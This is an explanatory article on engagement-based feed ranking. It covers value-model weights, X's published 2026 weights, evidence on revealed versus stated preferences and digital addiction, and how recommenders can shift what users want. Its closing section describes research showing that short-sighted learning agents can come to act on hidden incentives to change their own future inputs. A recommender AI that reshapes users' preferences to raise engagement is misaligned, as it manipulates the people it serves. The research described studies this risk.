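# How engagement-optimising recommender systems shape user preferences and public discourse

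## How a feed is ranked for engagement

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a much larger pool each user sees, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Spotify and Netflix all use one. Most large platforms order items mainly by predicted engagement, a method called engagement-based ranking. Engagement means any recorded action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching. The posts or videos a person will probably act on appear at the top of their screen.

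Attention is limited, so whatever comes first in a feed crowds out most of what comes later. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) note in *How Platform Recommenders Work* that critics have blamed Facebook's ranking for radicalising users, TikTok's for flooding teenagers with videos about eating disorders, and Twitter's for political bias. They add that people need some such filter to cope with the volume of content that appears each day. How far the critics are right depends a good deal on which actions the software predicts, how much each one counts, and what the company measures when it decides whether a change to the ranking has worked.

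### From newest first to predicted engagement

The first social media feeds were chronological, showing posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Such a feed is easy to build and understand, and researchers often use it as a baseline to measure the effects of ranking. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* gives two reasons why it works badly for a large platform. As the platform grows, users have more posts to choose from but no more time to read them, so the newest post is less likely to be the most interesting. Chronological order also encourages anyone who wants a wide audience to post constantly, because each new post goes to the top of their followers' feeds.

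Ranking by prediction also changed who could see a post. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three models of how posts spread, which every real platform mixes. In the subscription model, a post reaches the people who follow its author. In the network model, it spreads for as long as the people who see it keep sharing it. In the algorithmic model, it reaches people whose past engagement suggests similar interests, even if they don't follow the author or know anyone who does.

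*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking feeds by predicted engagement in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, and that Facebook and LinkedIn also made this change. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Its account of practice inside companies is unusually well informed, though some of its claims rest on participants' recollections rather than published data.

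### Four stages

Thorburn and colleagues pieced together the typical design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found the same sequence of stages on many platforms, though the details vary.

The first step is moderation, in which automated filters screen for nudity, spam, copyright violations and other content that the law or the platform's rules restrict. They remove an item from the pool or flag it for a lower position later. The platform typically does this once for all users, whereas every later step is personalised.

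Candidate generation then cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest one user. If a feed consists mostly of posts from followed accounts, the candidates are what those accounts have posted since the user last logged in, plus good items left over from earlier sessions. For other feeds, such as the YouTube homepage or Instagram's Explore page, running the full ranking model on every item would take too much computation. Engineers therefore choose the candidates with a smaller, less accurate model, sometimes trained to imitate the full one, and the full model ranks only the items that the smaller model selects.

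In the scoring stage, the software gives each remaining item a score and sorts the items from highest to lowest. Because it scores each item separately, the top of the list can be repetitive. For example, it might contain ten posts about the same political scandal if the scandal makes people angry enough to comment on all of them.

Re-ranking reduces repetition in the feed. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many videos in any run may closely resemble one another. The items that remain at the top form the slate, the set the user sees. A separate recommender system selects the advertisements that appear between them.

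### The value model

Most of the argument about engagement concerns the scoring stage, which has two parts. First, machine-learning models predict how likely a given user is to take each kind of action on a given item. Engineers train these models on records of past engagement and aim only for accuracy here. The prediction for a post is based roughly on how similar users have responded to similar posts, and Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, adds that a person's own behavioural history counts for more than age, location or social connections.

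A formula called the value model then turns the predictions into one score. It is a weighted sum: multiply each probability by a fixed number and add the results. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, thinks this describes almost every platform with personalised recommendations, including Netflix and Amazon. Brown reproduces the simplified version by Thorburn and colleagues, in which Pr stands for "the probability of" and dwell time is how long the user will look at the item:

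Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

The numbers are illustrative. The four positive terms are what Cunningham and colleagues call the core ranking algorithm. The negative terms appear only in the full algorithm, and they estimate what kind of item is being ranked, regardless of who sees it. In real systems, the full algorithm often has hundreds more terms, or rules that change the weights in particular contexts.

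An example with only likes, comments and shares shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a user has a 0.10 probability of liking a calm post, 0.02 of commenting on it and 0.01 of sharing it. For an angry post, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.03.

- Calm post: 1 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.26
- Angry post: 1 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.59

The angry post scores much higher than the calm one, even though the user is only half as likely to like it. If only likes counted, the calm post would rank first. The formula has no term for anger, so anger raises the post's score only by making people comment and share, actions the platform has chosen to weight heavily.

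Suppose a classifier gives the angry post a 4% chance of being clickbait and the calm post no chance. The penalty is 10 × 0.04 = 0.40, so the angry post drops to 0.19 and the order reverses. Any clickbait probability above 3.3% would reverse it. A term unrelated to engagement can therefore decide the ranking even when most of the formula is about engagement, which is why Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform optimises solely for engagement. Writers in Lawfare, several of whom work on Instagram's policies, make a similar complaint about the popular view of ranking and mention recency and survey answers among the other factors.

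Companies decide how much weight to give each action, such as a like or a share, in several ways. Some favour one action outright, as YouTube does with watch time. Facebook has personalised the weights to each user. Google and LinkedIn have used algorithms to search for the weights that most improve an overriding measure such as retention (whether people keep coming back). Companies also need to adjust the weights when the interface changes. For example, more people will press a bigger like button, so each like is less informative. Participants in the 2024 workshop broadly agreed that actions requiring effort or intent predict retention better than casual ones. A long comment is a better predictor than a short one, and a repost with added text is better than a bare repost.

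Finding the best weights is difficult. A company can test different weights on different groups of users, but each test needs many people and a long time, so it can try only a few of the possible combinations. It can instead look for patterns in existing data, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways no one has recorded. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the best weights.

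### X's ranking code in 2026

X, formerly Twitter, has published a working value model. It released an earlier formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* highlighted the high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a user marking a post as uninteresting. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish the new system's code and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The early releases contained mainly a demonstration version. X published the real weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

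The system follows the four stages fairly closely. According to *x algorithm*, xAI's documentation for the code, a component named Thunder supplies candidate posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, retrieves candidates from the rest of the platform. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. Safety labels can also limit a post to its author's followers. Phoenix then uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict how the user would react to each candidate. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions, each with its own weight.

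X keeps changing the weights. The newest set, from early December 2026, comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post by Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model. The post is his or her unofficial reading of the code, but its August figure for "not interested" matches Antipov's.

| Predicted action | Antipov, August 2026 | Mick, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
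| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, a reply or a quotation was also worth 5 and a plain repost 1. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them would leave the order of posts unchanged. The weight for copying a link fell from 40 times that of a like in August to about 28 times in December. The penalty for "not interested" grew in absolute terms but fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

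The August weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, not totals of likes and reports. X's developers added this correction the day after the weights appeared, because some readers had concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would be less than half the size of the like term. The large weight allows such a rare event to affect the ranking. Antipov explains that organised mass reporting should not bury a post either, because a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed.

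Negative terms can still determine a ranking. Under X's August weights, with comments counted as replies and shares as reposts, the angry post again leads, scoring about 0.46 to the calm post's 0.16. But that lead disappears if the viewer is as little as 0.7 of a percentage point more likely to mark the angry post "not interested" than the calm one.

After scoring the posts, the system adjusts their scores. It multiplies the score of each further post by the same author by a shrinking factor, which starts from 0.5 and never goes below 0.25. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, and a last component spreads similar posts apart. The system also raises new posts from smaller accounts to around the sixteenth position to measure how strangers respond to them.

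By December, X had added labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. Predicted replies are meant to add nothing to the score of a post labelled for soliciting replies, but Mick could not find the final switch in the public code to confirm that the rule is live. Another rule, built but turned off, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes, a pattern X calls "negativity".

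Outsiders can read all these weights, but they cannot calculate a real post's score for a given person because they don't have the predicted probabilities. The data X supplies for experimenting with the model are synthetic.

### What a platform maximises

A list of weights also doesn't show what the company is trying to achieve. "Platforms maximise engagement" can mean at least four things, which Cunningham and colleagues separate by level.

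The lowest level is the value model, which the software uses to sort items by predicted clicks, likes and so on. The next level is launch tests. An engineer who wants to change the ranking gives the new version to some users for one or two weeks. The company then decides whether to adopt it by comparing these users' clicks, impressions (the number of times items are shown to them) and measures of content quality with everyone else's. At the level above that, teams are responsible for the combined effect of everything they launch over six to twelve months. They measure it against a holdout group, a set of users who do not receive the new features, so that any difference between the groups reflects the features and not the season or the news. The top level is the goals of a whole team or company, such as revenue, daily users, or the share of views that go to posts that break the rules.

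A change can do well at one level and badly at another. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos for clicks alone and began to combine clicks with watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. The change would have failed a launch test judged on clicks but done well in a year-long comparison judged on retention. The reverse can also happen because, as Cunningham observes, individual teams often have short-run engagement targets, whatever the company's overall goals. An executive who denies that the company maximises engagement and a critic who finds measures of engagement throughout the ranking formula may therefore both be telling the truth.

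Survey answers have no natural unit, unlike clicks or minutes, so experimenters often report effects on attitudes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th.

### The cost of going back

Several platforms have kept some users on a more or less chronological feed for long periods, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test stopped. In longer experiments in 2020, average time spent fell over three months by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users off its ranked feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Platforms at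 the workshop reported the same pattern from unpublished experiments, with lower retention as well as less time spent, and the gap lasted for months or years.

The direction of the effect is about as well established as anything in this field, and it explains why a company would hesitate to give up ranking. The 20% figure, however, does not isolate the contribution of predicted engagement, because users in the comparison group had the full production algorithm, including its quality scores and other terms. The alternative was not purely chronological either, since these feeds typically kept some filters for quality and variety. The experiments also changed only the viewers' feeds, while everyone else on the platform kept posting for an audience that the ranked feed selected. If a platform switched all its users to the alternative feed at once, the people who post would adapt too, and none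 of these experiments estimated the result.

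## Whether engagement shows what people want

People spend less time on a platform when it takes the ranked feed away. Interpreting this as a preference for the ranked feed assumes that time spent indicates what people want. How well it does so depends partly on what "want" means.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices. If someone picks one option when another was available, the observer concludes that they prefer it, which is called a revealed preference. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that people also have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. These are usually called second-order preferences, and they can concern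 which preferences to have or which to act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a similar distinction between desires, which Brown illustrates with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to be one every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter.

Welfare is what is good for a person, and it can differ from what they do, what they say they prefer and what they want on reflection. Someone may watch short videos until 2 a.m., tell a survey that they prefer documentaries, wish they enjoyed the videos less, and suffer from the lost sleep whatever they think about it. Even a preference that survives reflection can make a person less happy. For example, following a war in the news every day may make people more anxious, yet they may still think it right to know.

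The defence of engagement-based ranking goes from revealed preference to welfare in two steps:

1. People engage with what they prefer.
2. Getting what they prefer makes people better off.
3. Therefore, ranking items by predicted engagement makes people better off.

One can believe in good faith that engagement shows what people want. Engagement data cover every user and cost little to collect. People also give up time to engage with something, whereas they can easily give a survey answer that makes them look good. A shopkeeper who reorders whatever sells relies on the same reasoning, usually without doing harm.

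### One action, many reasons

The economist Amartya Sen spent decades criticising the idea that choices reveal preferences. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen imagines a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. She takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. In both cases she likes apples and doesn't want to be greedy. An observer who sees only her choices and knows nothing about manners must conclude that her preference has reversed. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that people sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think is right even though another option would leave them better off, which makes those choices a poor guide to their welfare too.

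One person may reply to a post because they enjoyed it, and another because it is false and a relative might believe it. A value model that rewards predicted replies scores both replies the same way. Ashton and Franklin also note that people can choose only among the options open to them, so someone who watches the least dull of five videos has revealed little about what they would like to see. On a social media platform, the company whose software interprets that choice also selected the five videos.

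Sen's argument shows that engagement is ambiguous evidence of what people want, but not that it is biased in any particular direction. A defender of engagement metrics could hope that the errors average out over billions of clicks.

### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a reason why the errors might not average out. It begins with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

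Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The reflective self gets a value *v* from each item while it remains interested, and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item, it is still interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability *p*, an item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide whether to continue. They call this quality of the content "moreishness".

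A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is enjoying itself. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second, it has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one wastes *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

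Value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects the visit to be worth something. Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Content | Average session (items) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: *q* = 0.75, *p* = 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds interest longer: *q* = 0.80, *p* = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish: *q* = 0.75, *p* = 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
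| Very moreish: *q* = 0.75, *p* = 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| At the limit: *q* = 0.75, *p* = 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit: *q* = 0.75, *p* above 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows both show an average session of five items, but in one case the content has improved and the user is better off than at the start, while in the other the user is worse off. A company that measures only session length can't distinguish the two. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it can see how long they stay and not what the visit was worth to them.

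Moreishness is not always bad, because tempting content may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, with *q* still at 0.75, the value of a visit climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 when *p* is 0.5. Past that point the value falls, while sessions keep getting longer. They are longest when *p* is about 0.88, at between 11 and 12 items, and by then the visit is worth nothing to the user. Longer sessions therefore go with more valuable visits only until *p* reaches 0.5, and the data on session length don't show where that point is.

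The model proves that this could happen, but it doesn't show that it does or how much real content is like potato chips. It also assumes that users accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them and that the company has less information than real companies do. Many platforms track retention as well as session length, and retention is a better measure here because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But retention doesn't distinguish between users who get a value of 4 from each visit and users who get a value of 1, because both come back.

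### Time people would rather not have spent

An experiment can estimate how much social media use goes against people's own wishes. This bears on the second premise, because someone who wants to open Instagram at 11 p.m. may still be worse off by the standards they would have applied that morning.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an app to record the screen time of 1,933 American adults with Android phones, recruited in spring 2020. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent 153 minutes a day. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people consume more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. The experiment has a separate treatment for each.

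To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, then tracked their use after the payments stopped. During the paid weeks, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

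To test their self-control, a random 60% of participants received a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most users couldn't override it on the spot. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them in place until the last weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which would make little sense if they expected to make good choices without it.

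Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day (31% less) if they had no self-control problems. The experiment directly supports only 22 of those minutes. The rest comes from the model, in which each day's overuse strengthens the next day's habit, and depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting the limits, which probably increased the effect. However, weighting the sample to look more like the US population makes the estimate larger.

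Carrera and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2021, when their research on exercise showed that people may accept limits on their own future choices to please the experimenter, or simply by mistake. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks rather than accepting a strange contract once. They also estimated self-control problems differently, from how much people valued the payment scheme as an incentive to cut down, and got an even larger figure. The reply is fairly convincing, though no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment.

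The effects on welfare were much smaller than the effects on use. Being paid to cut down raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and the researchers detected no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary for policymakers, estimates the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. It compares this with estimates that a single platform provides Americans with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, and stresses that people can overuse a product and still gain from it overall.

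The experiment also did not isolate the effect of ranking. It measured whole apps, including web browsers, and a chronological Instagram might tempt people too. But it does show that time spent, which many value models count in an item's favour, includes many minutes that users would have chosen to prevent.

### Using what one wishes did not exist

Estimates of a platform's benefits usually come from asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because other people's use can make staying away painful. They tested the idea in 2023 with more than 1,000 students at American colleges, asking some about TikTok and others about Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers could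 later draw a random price and hold them to their answers.

The researchers asked students three questions. The first was how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks if nobody else did. Active users wanted $55 on average for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The second was how much they would want if the researchers were also paying all the other participating students at their university to deactivate. The averages fell to $39 and $37, so a smaller network was worth less to them. The third was whether they would want all these accounts, including their own, deactivated together. On average, users would pay $24 to have this done for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Among active users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram put a negative value on the platform's existence.

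These answers are consistent. On the TikTok averages, a user who stays off while others carry on is about $79 worse off over four weeks than if nobody used TikTok. A user who stays on is $24 worse off, a difference of $55. Each student is therefore right to keep using the app while others do, even though many would be better off if nobody used it. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, compares this to a party that a person will attend if it happens, perhaps to avoid offending the host, but would be glad to see cancelled. The Australian university UNSW (2026) describes a theoretical model with the same structure, in which people who dislike a platform join once the social disadvantage of staying off becomes too great.

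To check whether students simply dislike technology companies or other people's phone use, the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps. The students put a large positive value on those apps even when the question was about everyone's access. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when a follow-up question asked users why they stayed, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

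This evidence has limits. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students on a campus may care unusually much about what their peers are doing. The mass deactivation would also happen only if two-thirds of a university's students were recruited, although students who thought it more likely to happen valued the platform even more negatively. Asking users directly gave a different result for TikTok. Only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of Instagram's, so the share of TikTok users in the trap is quite uncertain. As with *Digital Addiction*, there seems to be no independent replication yet.

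The trap is in one way a harder problem for the defence of engagement ranking than weak self-control, because it doesn't depend on impulse, habit or error. The students could be perfectly rational, with preferences that stayed the same throughout the day, and their engagement would still not show that the platform makes them better off. Retention wouldn't show this either, since people in the trap keep coming back. But the trap concerns the platform as a whole, so it doesn't imply that, among the posts available, the ones students engage with are bad for them.

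### Why not just ask?

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, a platform could ask them. Defenders of engagement reply, with some good evidence, that the answers are no more reliable.

In Sunstein's nationally representative survey of Americans, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the platform but would demand $99 a month to stop. People usually want more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, but the ratio in many experiments is about two to one, and here it is about twenty to one. Sunstein suspects that some of the low answers are protests at being charged for something that has always been free, and he distrusts both figures as measures of welfare. This is a reason to doubt the exact dollar amounts in the trap study as well. It is a weaker reason to doubt the change of sign, because a tendency to overvalue what one already has should have made students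 less willing to pay to lose it.

Measures of well-being may also fail to show what people want. In an earlier experiment that Sunstein discusses, Allcott and other economists paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks. The median user had asked for $100 to do so. Those who left reported being happier and less anxious, yet they still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month. They may have been anchoring on their first answer, or the improvement may have been too small to notice. Or perhaps they cared about something the happiness questions left out. Those who left knew less about politics, for example, and some people will accept a little anxiety to stay informed or keep in touch with relatives. If so, their choices reflected what they valued better than their mood did.

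Stated preferences can also describe the reader someone would like to be. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the declared interests of 698 users of a news service with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, but shuffling the declared interests among users still gives 62%. The overlap between declared interests and the full set of most-clicked categories averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), against 0.16 for the shuffled lists. Declared interests evidently predict what people read, but only weakly. The comparison can't settle whether declared interests or clicks are the better record of what people want, since a person who asks for foreign news and clicks on celebrities may be overstating their interest in foreign news or giving in to their interest in celebrities.

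In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked twenty Americans aged 18 to 24 to each put together a news feed for an imaginary person, to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers. The participants' feeds drew on more reliable sources than one designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found their own feeds more satisfying. But they didn't have to use these feeds themselves, and people often make healthier choices for others than for themselves. The researchers had also selected participants who engaged with low-quality posts while saying they wanted better ones, so the study can't show how common that gap is. An audit in which researchers asked Twitter users which posts they wanted is better evidence of how common it is.

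Brown cites psychological research suggesting that people construct some preferences while answering questions about them. If so, the wording of a question helps determine the answer. Kim and colleagues point out practical problems with surveys: nobody can rate every post they see, frequent questions are a burden, and an opinion about one post is hard to extend to others. A company that wants to rank posts by survey answers must therefore predict most of those answers, mainly from users' behaviour.

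The remaining objection is that it is paternalistic to override what people do in favour of what they say they want or what is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, but their model can't justify that assumption. Someone who watches silly videos after a hard day may not want a company to decide that their better self would prefer a lecture. Second-order preferences don't settle the matter either, because, as Ashton and Franklin observe, a person can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. People also differ a great deal. In *Digital Addiction*, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and for 22% the paper's model attributes less than ten minutes of daily use to poor self-control. A rule strict enough to help the heaviest users would get in the way of many others.

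The objection is weaker than it looks as a defence of engagement ranking, because the company decides how much each of its users' actions counts. X, for example, gives a copied link far more weight than a like. It also subtracts points when it expects someone to press "not interested", and pressing that button is much closer to stating a preference than revealing one.

It is also possible to act on people's considered wishes without overruling their choices. Users set the time limits in *Digital Addiction* themselves and could opt out of them permanently, which about 4% did. In their 2026 summary, Allcott and colleagues suggest judging features by whether users would choose them in advance. Some features are so entertaining that people would happily allow themselves more of them tomorrow, while others are features people use today but would restrict tomorrow if they could. Both kinds increase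 time spent, and Allcott and colleagues say that regulators and courts need more research on how to tell them apart.

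## How a recommender can change what its users want

Using engagement to infer what people want is hard even when their wants stay the same, and harder if the ranking helps form those wants. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, not in what the feed shows them or what the system knows about them.

Suppose a woman who used to watch cookery videos now spends most evenings watching chess. This does not necessarily mean that her tastes have changed.

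### Other reasons for a change in behaviour

One possibility is that the system has become better at predicting what she already liked. She may have liked chess since childhood, but the platform had no record of it until she happened to click on a game.

A user may also watch more chess because it fills the top of her feed, whatever she would have picked from a wider choice. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment on Netflix in which each of eight groups of about a million users saw more titles from one category, such as films, and fewer from the rest. This kind of experiment measures how much people's viewing depends on what they are shown. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have to restore the usual mix and check whether the difference in viewing lasted.

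Or she may have learned something, for example that chess commentators can be funny. She wants to laugh as much as before, and only her beliefs about where to find a laugh have changed. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, measured this effect on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site rated most suitable and randomly divided them into three groups. Over six months, the site recommended films from only the first group. The researchers also asked users how good they expected certain films to be, including some from the second group. These questions drew attention to those films without recommending them. The researchers neither recommended nor asked about films in the third group.

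Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group, about 1.4% of those they were only asked about, and about 3% of the recommended ones. Noticing a film therefore explains little of the effect. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It left them better informed about how to get what they already wanted.

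Finally, she may watch chess out of habit. Participants in *Digital Addiction* who were paid to cut down on their apps still used them less for weeks after the payments stopped, but this doesn't show that they liked the apps less. The boundary between habit and preference is disputed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something, which would include some habits.

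To show a preference shift in the narrower sense, a researcher would have to offer people the same choice with the same information twice, once before they used a recommender and once long enough afterwards for habits to fade, and find that they chose differently. Hardly any research on recommenders comes close to meeting this standard.

### The feedback loop

A recommender shows some items, and the user acts on a few of them. These actions become training data, and the retrained model picks the next items. The data therefore record how people respond to earlier recommendations, not what they would choose from everything available. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) explains how a distortion at one stage of this loop grows at the next. In the simulations it reviews, popular items become more popular and unpopular items become even less popular.

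A user's profile, which is the system's record of that person, can drift while the person's tastes stay the same. A listener who likes jazz and folk equally may happen to click on a jazz track first. The system then recommends more jazz, the listener plays some of it, and within a month the listening history is mostly jazz. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated this process and found that users' profiles drifted with each round and that different groups of users came to look more alike. Bias grew more for women, who were a minority in the data.

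A second feedback loop changes the user's preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite psychological research showing that behaviour and preferences shape each other, so people often come to like what they already do. If playing jazz makes the listener fonder of jazz, the model's mistaken guess becomes correct, and the data look the same as if the listener had always preferred jazz.

Repetition increases liking only up to a point. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper on music streaming, describes a well-known pattern in which people like a song more over the first several hearings and then tire of it.

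### Why the planning horizon matters

Neither loop requires the system to plan, but planning adds an incentive to change users, because a system that plans can trade some engagement now for users who are easier to satisfy later.

Suppose a system can show a user one of two topics. The probability that the user engages with topic A is always 0.50. For topic B, it starts at 0.40 and rises by 0.05 with each showing, up to a maximum of 0.80. The table gives the expected number of engagements if the system shows the same topic every time.

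| Showings | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.2 |

A system that looks one step ahead shows A, because A's 0.50 is higher than B's 0.40. Since it never shows B, the user's interest in B never grows, and the system makes the same choice all 20 times. A system that plans for all 20 showings chooses B and gets 42% more engagement. The topics tie at five showings, so A is better over fewer showings and B over more. Mixing the topics never produces more engagement than showing only the better one. Choosing B loses little engagement early on, because B's cumulative total is never more than 0.15 engagements below A's.

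Systems that plan like this usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions bring the most total reward. Engineers set how far ahead the system plans with a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. If γ is 0, the system counts only the immediate reward and is called "myopic". If the showings in the example continue indefinitely, B is the better choice when γ is above about 0.68.

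A one-step system can still change what its users want. If B happens to be trending and the user sees it three times, the probability of engagement with B rises to 0.55, and the system will choose B from then on. But it will not start showing B to bring this about, because that would lower engagement on the first two showings.

### Short-sighted learners that act as if they plan

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that keeping a system short-sighted can fail to remove the incentive. An "auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender can cause one by driving some users away or by changing the interests of those who stay. The incentive to do so is "hidden" if the algorithm could score better by causing such a shift but behaves as if it couldn't.

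"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes simple tests of whether an incentive stays hidden, meaning that the agent doesn't act on it. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that considers only the current round should always defect, and with ordinary training the agents almost always did.

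Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of selection called population-based training. This method trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, and makes small random changes to their settings. The agents then often cooperated, even though each one's learning rule still ignored the future. An agent that had cooperated in the previous round was receiving the benefit when the procedure compared agents, so it scored higher than its rivals and the procedure copied it. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

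Cooperation also emerged without selection. In three of five runs with γ set to 0 and no outer layer, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so it credited its current cooperation with points that its earlier cooperation had earned.

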